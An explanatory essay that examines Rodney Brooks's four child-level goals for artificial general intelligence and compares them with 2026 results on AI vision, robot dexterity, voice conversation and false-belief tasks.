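# Rodney Brooks's four child-level goals for artificial general intelligence

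## What did Brooks propose, and why did he measure AI against children?

In July 2018 the Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed four goals for research in artificial intelligence (AI), each of them an ability that ordinary children have by a certain age. They come from *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, the last part of a four-part essay on his blog, which Robohub, in *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018), dates to 15 July. Researchers, he wrote, should try to build machines that can:

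- recognise objects as well as a two-year-old;
- understand language as well as a four-year-old;
- use their hands as skilfully as a six-year-old;
- understand other people as well as an eight-year-old.

Brooks presented the four goals as early steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly as broad a range of abilities as a person. He set no deadlines and deliberately defined no test for whether a goal had been met.

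Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he ran the AI laboratory for ten years, according to the host of his 2018 Strachey lecture in Oxford. In the mid-1980s he grew impatient with robots that had to build a detailed model of their surroundings before moving. He began building robots that ran many simple links between sensing and acting in parallel. Brooks writes in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the first part of the essay, that this approach has put more than 20 million robots into people's homes. The best known is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by iRobot, a company he co-founded.

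Brooks's businesses give him a stake in what he writes about. At the time of the 2018 essay he had Rethink Robotics, which he co-founded in 2008 to build factory robots that work beside people, as Martin Ford noted when interviewing him for a book. He later founded Robust.AI, which sells non-humanoid warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in his argument that Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are doomed to fail. Tim Fernholz reported that view in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile that Robust.AI promotes on its website. Bias is less of a concern in the 2018 essay, because there he used his own product as evidence of failure. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, he pointed out that the two-fingered gripper Rethink was selling in 2017 had the same basic mechanism as the one on a robot arm he had programmed at Stanford forty years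 before.

### Two jobs in place of the Turing test

Brooks set out the goals at the end of a long argument. In Part I he reviewed four traditions of AI research: programs that reason with symbols, neural networks, classical robotics with its geometric maps, and his own behaviour-based robots. He scored each from one to three on six qualities, including spatial understanding and the handling of ambiguity, so the maximum total was 18. The four traditions each got eight or nine. He gave a human child 600 as a joke, but he did think AI was far behind, and expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years.

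The popular measure of that distance was the Turing test, after a game that Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and has to say whether it is a person or a machine. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks dismissed the test because stupid chatbots had done well at it, and proposed two jobs instead. The first is that of an eldercare worker (ECW), a robot that gives an ageing person physical help at home for ten or twenty years. Its tasks include helping a frail and perhaps confused client, whom Brooks calls Rodney, into and out of bed, supporting a body that it could easily injure. The second is that of a services logistics planner (SLP), a bodiless agent that a hospital asks to design a dialysis ward. The planner has to realize, without being told, that on a day of terrible traffic several patients will arrive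 late for a treatment they cannot live without, and it has to plan for this. Brooks adds the condition that no dialysis ward has ever existed, so the planner cannot simply learn from thousands of earlier ones.

Part III lists seven things that were hard for AI in 2018: perception, manipulation, reading a book, diagnosing and repairing household faults, relating maps to the behaviour of people and robots, writing and debugging programs, and forming a bond with people. In Part IV, Brooks turns to what researchers should do about these problems. He asks for systems with an ongoing existence of their own and for built-in modules, which designers supply in advance instead of leaving the system to learn them from data. He sets the four goals separately, as a way to tell whether this work is making progress. Together, the two jobs require all four abilities, though the planner doesn't need the dexterity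 because it has no hands.

Brooks's examples suggest why he chose children over the adults who do such jobs, though he never states the reason explicitly. Machines learned to do some difficult adult tasks early on without gaining general intelligence. Brooks recalls that in 1961 a program James Slagle wrote for his doctorate beat MIT undergraduates on the first-year calculus exam, running on a computer less powerful than the chip in a modern car key. A two-year-old who knows no calculus can recognise a chair of a kind she has never seen.

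Brooks also has a more practical reason to keep people as the model. Human intelligence is the only example of what he wants to build, and he thinks people will not accept machines whose behaviour they cannot understand. He does not insist that machines copy people, though. A machine may reach a child's level in a different way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

### Performance and competence

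The choice of children fits a distinction Brooks had been making for some years between performance and competence. Performance is what a system does on one particular task, and competence is the general ability that people infer from it. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (September 2017), he listed confusing the two as the third of seven mistakes that lead to bad forecasts.

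A person's performance on one task is usually a good guide to what else they can do. A traveller who gets clear directions from a stranger in a foreign city will also ask that stranger how to pay on the bus, because someone who knows the streets probably knows the buses. Brooks (2017) argued that this inference fails for machines. His example was a program that could correctly label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can do that also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether anyone can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The program had none of this knowledge and could not even take a question as input. He had made the same argument two years earlier in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), using chess programs that beat every human player but cannot explain to a pupil why a certain type of move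 is good.

Chatbots that accept images now answer the Frisbee questions easily, but Brooks's warning still applies. Human abilities are a poor guide to how far an AI system's success at one task carries over to others, so this has to be tested separately for each system.

For this reason, Brooks objects to measuring AI with exams of any kind. People who write a science test for thirteen-year-olds can assume that a pupil who passes generally understands the topics around the questions. Brooks observes that they don't even need to think about this, because that is how people know how to write tests. A program may give the same answers without any of the surrounding knowledge, in which case its score shows little more than that it can answer the questions on that test.

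### A standard without a test

Brooks refused to define the four goals by tests. He compared them to art and pornography, which people recognise without a formal definition. He wanted the judges to be "generally informed people" who have spent long periods with both the AI system and children of the right age. He also ruled out competitions for ECW and SLP, and would let the market pick the best machines.

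This guards against real abuses. Turing used his game as a device for discussing objections to machine intelligence. Others turned it into tournaments, and Brooks says the winners were chatbots with no intelligence at all. He also thinks contests encourage groupthink, because a whole field puts its effort into gaming the same rules.

Brooks wants to do without competition on performance, but his own history of the field partly counts against this. He credits the driving contests of DARPA, the US defence research agency, with leading directly to the work on self-driving cars. He also says robots became good at mapping their surroundings because of a well-defined problem, cheap robots, enough computing power and researchers all over the world "competing on performance".

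The wording of the standard is also inconsistent. Brooks calls the goals "unambiguous levels of competence" and, two paragraphs later, calls competence a "much fuzzier notion" than performance. Both descriptions may hold, because nobody who knows four-year-olds doubts that they can hold a conversation, but any measurement of a machine against that level is rough. Judges have to infer competence from a great many performances, and Brooks himself writes that his informed people would "gauge the performance" of the system. His standard differs from an exam in the length and variety of the observation and, above all, in its novelty. He comes close to saying this about dexterity, when he asks for a robot that can do a child's tasks in a new environment with objects it has not met before. That condition is probably the most usable part of the standard, because an experimenter can check it.

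Because Brooks refuses to set tests, nobody can show that a machine has met one of his goals. He does not say how many judges must agree, how long they must watch, or how to count a machine that has a far larger vocabulary than any four-year-old but a poorer sense of when to speak. A sceptic can always find something else that children do and the machine does not, and an enthusiast can always dismiss it as trivial. Brooks compares evaluating ECW and SLP, which he expects to take many years, to evaluating a doctorate, which has no multiple-choice test either. But a doctoral candidate has named examiners, who read a finished thesis and give a verdict. The market is a weak substitute for such examiners, because a machine can sell well by doing one narrow job reliably, as the Roomba does.

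### How the goals took shape

A standard like this can also drift over time, and the goals are old enough to check whether it has. In 2001 the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems printed comments by several roboticists, beginning with Paolo Dario's *Who Wants a Nosy Butler?* (2001). Brooks wrote there that visual object recognition was the fundamental limit on robots. Small children do it without effort, he wrote, but no robot could reliably tell a mobile phone from a wallet, and researchers found it hard to get money for the problem. Dario cited the neuroscientist Tommaso Poggio's explanation that such skills look easy because nature has refined perception over millions of years, whereas people developed rules of reasoning only in the last few millennia.

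By about 2005 Brooks had attached ages to his goals. Laura Spinney's article for The Scientist, *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, gave his career goals as the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. The dexterity goal was already partly commercial. According to The Cornell Daily Sun (2005), he said in a talk that April that robot arms for manufacturing would need the dexterity of a six-year-old, and that he hoped for robots that would look after old people at home. These home robots were an early outline of his later eldercare worker (ECW).

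Brooks had listed all four goals together by June 2008, in an article for *The Singularity*, a special report of the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He called them capabilities that "any true AGI would have to possess". He used the list again in *Robotics*, a set of lecture slides from around the end of that year, with "social sophistication" in place of social understanding. Over the next ten years, he changed what he put under the four headings but hardly changed the headings themselves.

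| Goal | Brooks's examples in 2008 | What he added in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, age two | Recognising unfamiliar shoes as shoes | Judging what an object is for; learning a new category from one example |
| Language, age four | Accents, noise, idioms, incomplete sentences | Turn-taking, gaze, tone of voice, context carried over many minutes |
| Dexterity, age six | Tying shoelaces, picking up a playing card, handling unseen things in a pocket | Dressing, cutting vegetables, using chopsticks, lifting a cat |
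| Social understanding, age eight | Knowing what another person could have seen and so could know | Inferring desires and intentions from what people do |

Between 2008 and 2018, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, transformed AI and changed Brooks's list. In 2008 he wrote that understanding accents and speech in noisy rooms was mostly hard or impossible for computers. In 2018 he praised the "remarkable progress" of speech recognition over the previous five years and put more emphasis on the parts of conversation that go beyond recognising words. He included learning from a single example as an open challenge to deep learning, which then needed very many. His assessment of robot hands barely changed. He judged that robots in 2008 could at most do one of the listed tasks with one particular object, and that robots in 2018 could do none of them in the general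 case.

Brooks may well have meant the full ability from the start and only described more of it in 2018. Even so, a laboratory that had worked from the 2008 text for ten years, and had taught its system to recognise every shoe, would still have fallen short of the 2018 version.

Brooks had also grown more cautious about timing. In the 2008 report, he wrote that a machine with all four capabilities might take ten years, or a hundred. He doubted that AGI would come before 2030, but saw no reason why humanoid robots should not have dexterous hands by mid-century. In the 2018 essay, he gave no dates for the goals. In August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he wrote that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Counting from the 2018 essay, that would mean 2028 to 2038, though Brooks did not make this forecast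 himself.

Brooks calls the four children's abilities crucial for AGI, but he also says that a field which had achieved them would have come only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence. Machines could therefore meet all four goals without contradicting his long timetable for AGI. A machine would count against his view if it did the work of ECW or SLP as well as a person but still lacked the abilities he calls crucial.

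## Can machines recognise objects like a two-year-old and handle them like a six-year-old?

Vision models can now name far more things than any two-year-old. When answering questions about pictures, they can probably do most of what Brooks asked for under object recognition. They still lack a toddler's ability to permanently learn a new kind of object from one example. Robots are much further behind a six-year-old at handling objects. The best robots now succeed at some household tasks in laboratories, but none has a child's range of skills in an unfamiliar kitchen.

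### Chairs, rocks and colours

Brooks wrote in the 2018 essay that a two-year-old sees an object's colour as stable when the light changes, and has words for at least a few colours. She recognises a chair by what it is for, even if it has the wrong number of legs or is small enough for a doll. She can also see that a rock would do as a seat. Brooks once tested a two-year-old girl from the audience at a public talk by holding up one of his keys. She told him with some scorn that it was "a key", though she had never seen that particular one before.

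The girl's answer is the easy case, because ordinary keys look alike. The chair is harder, because Brooks imagines one that shares no visual features with any chair the child has seen. He thought neural networks of the time classified images in a completely different way from children. Models trained on both text and images have since learned a great deal about what objects are for. Given a photograph of a hillside, a current chatbot can usually identify which rock is flat enough to sit on and which would support a person's back, though the evidence for this comes mostly from everyday use. Unlike the chatbot, a toddler also tests her choice by climbing onto the rock.

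At least some test results exist for colour. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 picture questions that ordinary adults find easy. They kept a question only if three people all answered it correctly, and rejected any that needed knowledge from outside the picture, which rules out most questions about what an object is for. They then removed questions that models found easy. Models had three attempts at each remaining question and needed one correct answer to solve it. On questions about colour, the best of eight models, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max, solved 69.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 65.4%.

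Because of the filtering, these percentages are a poor guide to how often models get colours wrong in daily life, but they show that the best models can fail three times in a row on colours that adults name easily. A proper test of whether the models have a toddler's colour constancy would instead show them the same object under different lights.

### Learning "giraffe" from one example

Brooks's most demanding example is a two-year-old who has never come across a giraffe in any form. According to Brooks, a single drawing, photograph, stuffed toy or film, or a few seconds with a live giraffe, is enough for her to recognise giraffes in all these forms for the rest of her life. He presented this as a challenge to deep learning.

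Current models also recognise giraffes in all these forms, but their training data contained a great many giraffes. Their success is therefore no evidence of one-shot learning, which is learning a new category from a single example.

A fair test needs an animal that the model cannot have seen before, so the experimenter has to invent one. She could draw a striped creature with six legs, give it a made-up name and put the drawing in the model's prompt. The model would then have to find the creature among photographs of stuffed toys, some of them very similar. Current models can often do this sort of task, because they can compare several pictures in one prompt. It is less clear how reliably they can match a line drawing to a toy. HumanSightBench does not test this, because each of its questions includes only one picture.

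Even a perfect score on that test would not show that a model can remember the new animal, as the child in Brooks's example does. A model's internal settings do not change when it reads a prompt, so it loses the new animal when the conversation ends. Brooks gives the same gap as a reason why conversational agents lack long-term context in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He thinks that filling it will take "some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous model updating". Software can work around the problem by saving the drawing and adding it to later prompts. That may be good enough for many uses, but the model then has to look the animal up each time, whereas the child knows it. Brooks wrote that one example would "forever lock the concept" into the child's mind, and the models fail by that standard.

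### Vision tests based on children's puzzles

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the test that comes closest to comparing models with young children. Its 388 questions need little language and are based on textbooks for children under twelve and tests of visual development. A typical task is to spot the odd one out, follow a line through a tangle or imagine a solid shape from another side. When the test was published in January 2026, the best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults. In a small pilot study, it was also about 20% behind six-year-olds. It was especially bad at following lines to their ends, scoring 13.2% against 89.5% for adults. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images.

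Much of this gap closed within six months. In its July 2026 announcement of the K3 model, Kimi (2026) listed BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models could write and run Python programs as they worked, for example to enlarge part of a picture. Children have no such help, but Brooks never required machines to use the same methods as children.

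The new scores did not carry over to every kind of picture. In HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 10.7% of the counting questions, and the best model solved 27.5%. Some skills have also proved harder to improve than others. *ResVision* (2026) describes a better way of resizing images and letting models inspect details. It raised four models' average BabyVision score from 42% to 78% for telling similar shapes apart, but only from 40% to 51% for following lines and paths.

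Few of these failures count against Brooks's goal, though they matter to anyone who relies on a model's vision. Two-year-olds can't count high enough to answer a HumanSightBench question about how many eggs three trays can hold. About 71% of the benchmark consists of reading text and interpreting structured images such as charts, which two-year-olds can't do either. Chen and colleagues compared models with children aged three and over, and a two-year-old would probably fail many of their mazes. A direct comparison with two-year-olds would need spoken questions and real objects, such as odd chairs and unfamiliar toys.

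### What a six-year-old's hands can do

Brooks's six-year-old can tie her shoelaces, use chopsticks, lift a cat, turn on a tap and open food containers. Before touching an object, she can usually tell whether it needs one hand, two hands, or both arms and her chest, and she shapes her hand as she reaches for it. The hardest part for a robot is doing all this in a new place with unfamiliar objects, as Brooks requires.

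Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is among the strongest recent attempts. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable model of this kind in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The best-known result comes from a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. It worked without a human operator and succeeded 96% of the time.

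That result is impressive for a factory, but the robot handled a known set of parts in a known place, which is almost the opposite of Brooks's condition. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind had not disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how long each one took. A 4% failure rate also means one mistake in every 25 attempts, which could be a serious problem on a production line.

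DeepMind's laboratory tests are closer to the six-year-old's list. They covered more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and serving food with tongs. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, but relative gains do not show how often the robot succeeds. A second Chinese outlet, 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gave absolute rates for a few tasks:

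| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a black toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are large improvements, and DeepMind released the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, only in July. But the robot still fails with the dustpan about half the time, which falls short of what a six-year-old can do. The rates also come from laboratory tests with particular objects, so they are weak evidence of how well the robot would handle the tools in someone else's garage.

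*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks's most recent assessment, from mid-2026, says that nobody had yet shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Brooks complained that the homes in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people. He sells rival robots, but he also has relevant experience, because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes.

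Videos are also weak evidence because a person may be controlling the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that humanoid companies publish videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that all their in-person demonstrations were teleoperated. At that time, the companies' plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators. If a teleoperated robot folds a shirt, its hands are good enough for the job, but the operator supplies the skill.

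### Why Brooks expects humanoids to fail

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the money going into humanoid robots would not make them skilful with their hands. He mainly criticised Tesla and the start-up Figure, which planned to train robots on videos of people doing manual work, hoping to repeat deep learning's success with speech, images and text.

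Brooks replies that those successes depended on how engineers prepared the data. Speech recognition, for instance, starts from a signal that software has divided into short frames and frequency bands. The methods came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs. Photography did something similar for sight, and writing for language. Nobody has developed an equivalent technology for recording, transmitting and replaying touch.

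People use touch constantly when they handle things. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips, fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. People also feel forces through their muscles and tendons, and video doesn't record any of these sensations.

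Recording a teleoperated robot instead of a person solves only part of the problem. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that operators usually cannot feel the forces at the robot's wrists and can do little more than open and close its fingers. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels, which may be why so many demonstrations feature laundry.

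Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most projects train a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses at each moment to its next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. When someone looks for keys in a bag, for example, the plan is to reach in, feel around, and pull out whatever feels like keys. If so, a robot would have to learn how to make such plans and how to adjust them by touch. Brooks bases this on personal experience and some of the research on touch, and he presents it more tentatively than his point about data.

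Brooks's doubt about whether learning is the right approach at all is weaker still. In the January 2026 scorecard, he admitted that this part of the argument "may not hold up", but he was confident that companies were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, and would continue to do so for at least ten years.

### The case for more data

The best reply to Brooks is an analogy with language models. Many researchers used to believe that a machine could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machine has never seen or felt. Brooks concedes that language models surprised almost everyone, including him, by doing well without that experience. One reader argued in the comments on his essay that dexterity might go the same way, with enough video making up for a robot's missing sense of touch. Figure adds that humanoids are particularly well placed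 to learn from video of people, because "their perspectives and kinematics mirror our own".

The analogy is a good reason not to rule out learning from video. It is less useful for predicting when this will work, because the internet supplied language models with a vast amount of text, and no comparable store of data on skilled handling exists. The same reader made this point and thought that creating one by hand could take a century. Language models also learned from text, which is what they had to produce, whereas a robot has to produce forces, and a video shows only the effects of those forces.

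Other readers argued that touch might be replaceable. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. Another reader suggested that robots could use different sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not object, because he had claimed only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough on their own.

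This makes his position narrower than the title of his essay suggests, and it affects which results count against it. A robot with good touch sensors that learned to tie shoelaces would fit his argument about data. DeepMind's results are more of a problem for his January 2026 remark that learning methods had "failed to accelerate performance" in jointed hands. Closing a lid and unhooking a mug involve a lot of contact, and a learned model improved sharply at both. But the dispute over video will need a harder test, perhaps the one Brooks describes in reply to a reader, which involves reaching into a bag, recognising objects by feel and pulling out the right one. If a robot trained only on video could do that with a stranger's bag, it would show that Brooks is wrong about video.

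### Brooks's forecasts for hands and humanoids

Brooks did give dates for robot hands, predicting on 1 January 2018 that dexterous ones would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040 ("I hope!"). In January 2026 he judged that progress on jointed hands had been very slow. He expected the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly by then. He left his 2018 dates unchanged in mid-2026.

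He was much more positive about suction grippers, which had become far better than any jointed hand at picking items out of a jumbled pile. A suction cup is soft, so it adapts to the surface it touches, and the vacuum holds the item. The robot only has to choose the right spot, and Brooks thinks it might learn to do that from images alone. Packaging companies have helped by choosing plastics that do not tear under suction. He concludes that the most useful robot hands may be specialised for particular items, such as fruit or clothing. That is plausible business advice, but it gives up on the six-year-old goal, because a child's hand is valuable for handling many different tasks, such as tying a lace and lifting a cat.

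Brooks's eldercare worker would also need to lift living things. In mid-2026 he wrote that no robot had reliably demonstrated even one of the main tasks of physical care, such as helping someone out of bed or onto the toilet. Walking humanoids are also dangerous if they fall. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks reckons that the energy it needs to keep its balance also goes up eightfold. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid. A commenter writing on behalf of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied in 2025 that a robot safe enough to work alongside people in industry was 24 months away. Brooks told him not to expect one that soon.

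Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots by about 2040, but he thinks many will have wheels and simple grippers and that people will still call them humanoids.

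## Can machines converse like a four-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old?

Brooks points out that most four-year-olds cannot read or write, so his language goal is about talking and listening. The four-year-old he describes takes turns, knows when she is interrupting, and picks up meaning from tone of voice and gaze. She can follow a stranger with a strong accent in a noisy room and keep track of a conversation for many minutes. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind current chatbots, handle complicated sentences far better than she does. Systems that talk aloud are weaker, especially at waiting through pauses and acting on tone of voice. LLMs can also pass the one test Brooks describes for an eight-year-old's understanding of people, but most children pass it by about five.

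### Sentences and memory

Brooks's goal describes a four-year-old who understands subtle differences of tense, talks about hypothetical events and enjoys nonsense. Anyone can test these abilities in a current chatbot, which will discuss what would have happened if the dog had eaten the birthday cake, or keep up a game in which trousers are a kind of soup. Machines surpassed four-year-olds on this part of the goal some years ago.

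Current models also meet the memory requirement as Brooks worded it, at least in text. He asked for "the context generated by many minutes of conversation", and they can take in a transcript of several hours. In a separate, stricter forecast in January 2018, he predicted a conversational agent that carries long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. In January 2024 Brooks judged that half of this had happened. ChatGPT could talk aloud without falling into recognisable patterns, but it had no memory that it could update beyond the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been "too optimistic".

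By then, the complaint about memory was partly out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and its main competitors have added similar features. The model itself still learns nothing permanently, but Brooks had asked for an agent that carries context by any means. An assistant that remembers a user's allergy from last spring does this to some extent. In his 2026 comment, Brooks also goes beyond his original forecast by asking for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". It is probably fair to say that products met the original forecast late and imperfectly.

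### Taking turns

A machine can take turns in conversation without understanding language. In Part III of the essay, Brooks describes Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal built for the doctorate she defended in 2000. Kismet knew no English and spoke only nonsense words, but it reacted to tone of voice. A visitor had a fairly coherent conversation with it, partly by adjusting his timing to suit the robot. People may do the same for today's assistants, which makes it hard to tell from a smooth demonstration how much the assistant understands.

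Earlier voice assistants treated silence as the end of a turn, so they interrupted people who had only paused, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*. Newer "full-duplex" systems listen while they speak. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes one of them, GPT-Live-1, which can also pass harder reasoning to a stronger model.

A model that listens all the time can still mistake a pause for the end of a turn. *D2* (2026) presents a research model that replied in 99.2% of cases when a speaker had finished, after about half a second on average, but stayed quiet during only 21.3% of short pauses in the middle of a turn. A rival model, BayLing-Duplex, stayed quiet during 72.2% of these pauses but took more than five seconds to reply. A system can score well on prompt replies by responding at most pauses, so neither measure is very informative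 without the other.

People avoid this trade-off by predicting when a speaker will finish. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, cite research in which listeners anticipated the end of a turn about 200 milliseconds before it came, and a study in which children aged one and two could predict changes of speaker. The best of 14 systems in *TurnBench* (2026) detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a typical delay of 368 milliseconds.

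Commercial products sometimes interrupt the speaker and sometimes fail to reply. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which used hesitant, disfluent speech, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime had the lowest interruption rate, at 13.5%. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 failed to reply in 22% of the scenarios.

Voice agents also lose their place when interrupted. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial agents, including GPT-Live-1, with a simulated user. In some conversations, the user interrupted a spoken report to ask a question or request a pause, and the agent then had to resume where it had stopped. Four of the five left out at least 23% of the information on average. When the user changed a set of requests while the agent was still working on them, even the best agent reported everything it should have in only 55% of cases.

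No four-year-old could complete those tasks, which included travel and shopping. Four-year-olds also lose track of what they were saying when someone interrupts them, so these results don't clearly show that the machines fall short of Brooks's standard. The mid-turn pauses are better evidence that they do, because waiting for someone to finish is part of the turn-taking he described.

### Tone of voice

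In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on calls in which the caller's voice contradicted their words. Each system handled each call five times, for a total of 20 runs per call.

| Call | Caller's voice | Expected response | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher calls back; caller insists nothing is wrong | Crying | Send help to check | Ended the call in all 20 runs |
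| Bank checks a transfer of $8,400 | Frightened | Refer it to other staff | Approved it in 19 of 20 runs |
| Charity recruits a volunteer, who agrees | Sarcastic | Do not sign the caller up | Signed the caller up in all 20 runs |

When the researchers asked directly whether the caller sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems usually answered correctly, but they didn't use this information when deciding what to do. Instructing them not to act on the words alone helped with the bank transfer, which they then escalated in 15 of 20 calls where the caller sounded frightened, but they still hung up on the crying caller in 19 of 20 calls.

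Brooks also wrote that four-year-olds can work out a speaker's age from the voice. Bartelds and colleagues had older-sounding voices read lines written for a young child and asked AI systems how old the speaker was. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 never guessed an adult age in 40 attempts, while Google's system guessed one 19 times. The voices were synthetic, but human listeners heard them as adults. GPT-Live-1 came out later and may do better.

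Some models cannot even identify a speaker's tone. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compares three audio models on sentences spoken in seven styles, where guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The best model scored 53.7%, and the other two scored close to 20%. One of those two labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in every style, including when the speaker was laughing.

Real four-year-olds are a less demanding standard than Brooks suggests. In 2001 the psychologists Bruce Morton and Sandra Trehub played children and adults sentences that described a happy event in a sad tone of voice, or the reverse. Adults judged the speaker's feelings by the tone, while four-year-olds relied almost entirely on the words. A voice system that takes cheerful words in a sad voice at face value is making a mistake typical of that age. Sobbing is a much stronger signal than a sad tone, so this does not excuse hanging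 up on the crying caller.

### Accents, noise and groups

Short answers are still difficult for speech recognition. *CARB* (2026) tested speech recognition models on accented speakers and found word error rates of 34% to 68% on single-word responses. Giving the models the context of the answer generally helped, but it also made them more likely to transcribe the answer the context suggested when the speaker had said something else. This matters for Brooks's goal because his four-year-old can understand a word or two interjected by someone whose accent is new to her.

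Noise and accents also affect how well voice agents complete tasks. In *τ-Voice* (March 2026), the best agent completed 51% of its tasks with clean audio and American accents, and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. A text model completed 85%. Progress since then has been fast. For GPT-Live-1, He and colleagues cite a result of 84.7% on English tasks, though the conditions may have been different.

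In a group, a child also has to know who is talking to whom. Fukuda and colleagues tested this with recordings of four-person design meetings. After each utterance, people and models had to identify whom the speaker was addressing. Twelve people were right 66.6% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 61.4% of the time. The people were not native English speakers, so native speakers might have done better.

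The model seems to have relied mostly on the transcript, since its accuracy fell only to 59.6% when the researchers removed both sound and video. Accuracy rose to 64.1% when they told it where the speaker was looking, even though the video already showed this. But gaze information does not always help. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier test on three-person conversations, in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% when it received estimates of gaze. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%.

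Both models are old by late 2026. An outside observer of a meeting also has a harder task than Brooks's child, because the child is part of the conversation and mainly needs to know whether a remark is meant for her. A test closer to his goal would put a voice assistant on the table during a family meal and count how often it answered a question meant for someone else.

### The toy elephant

Brooks's eight-year-old can say what she believes, wants and intends, and knows that other people's beliefs, desires and intentions may differ from hers. His main example is the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict the actions of a person whose belief about a situation is wrong. A child watches someone learn that Box A contains a toy elephant and Box B is empty. That person leaves the room, and the experimenter moves the elephant to Box B as the child watches. The experimenter then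 asks the child where the person will look for the elephant after coming back. The correct answer is Box A, because the person did not see the move.

Most children can answer this question well before they are eight. When Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983, none of the three-year-olds they tested passed, but 57% of children aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine. Later studies, many with simpler stories, found that children usually begin to pass at about four or five.

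Understanding beliefs about beliefs is closer to the eight-year-old level Brooks set. In a story that Perner and Wimmer used in 1985, John and Mary each find out separately that an ice-cream van has moved, but John doesn't know that Mary has found out. Children have to say where John thinks Mary has gone to buy her ice cream, and they usually start to get this right at six or seven. The elephant example is therefore a few years too easy for the goal it illustrates, and passing it would show at most one part of what Brooks had in mind.

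### From answering questions to acting

Language models began to pass false-belief tests in 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so someone who cannot see inside will think it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person would think so.

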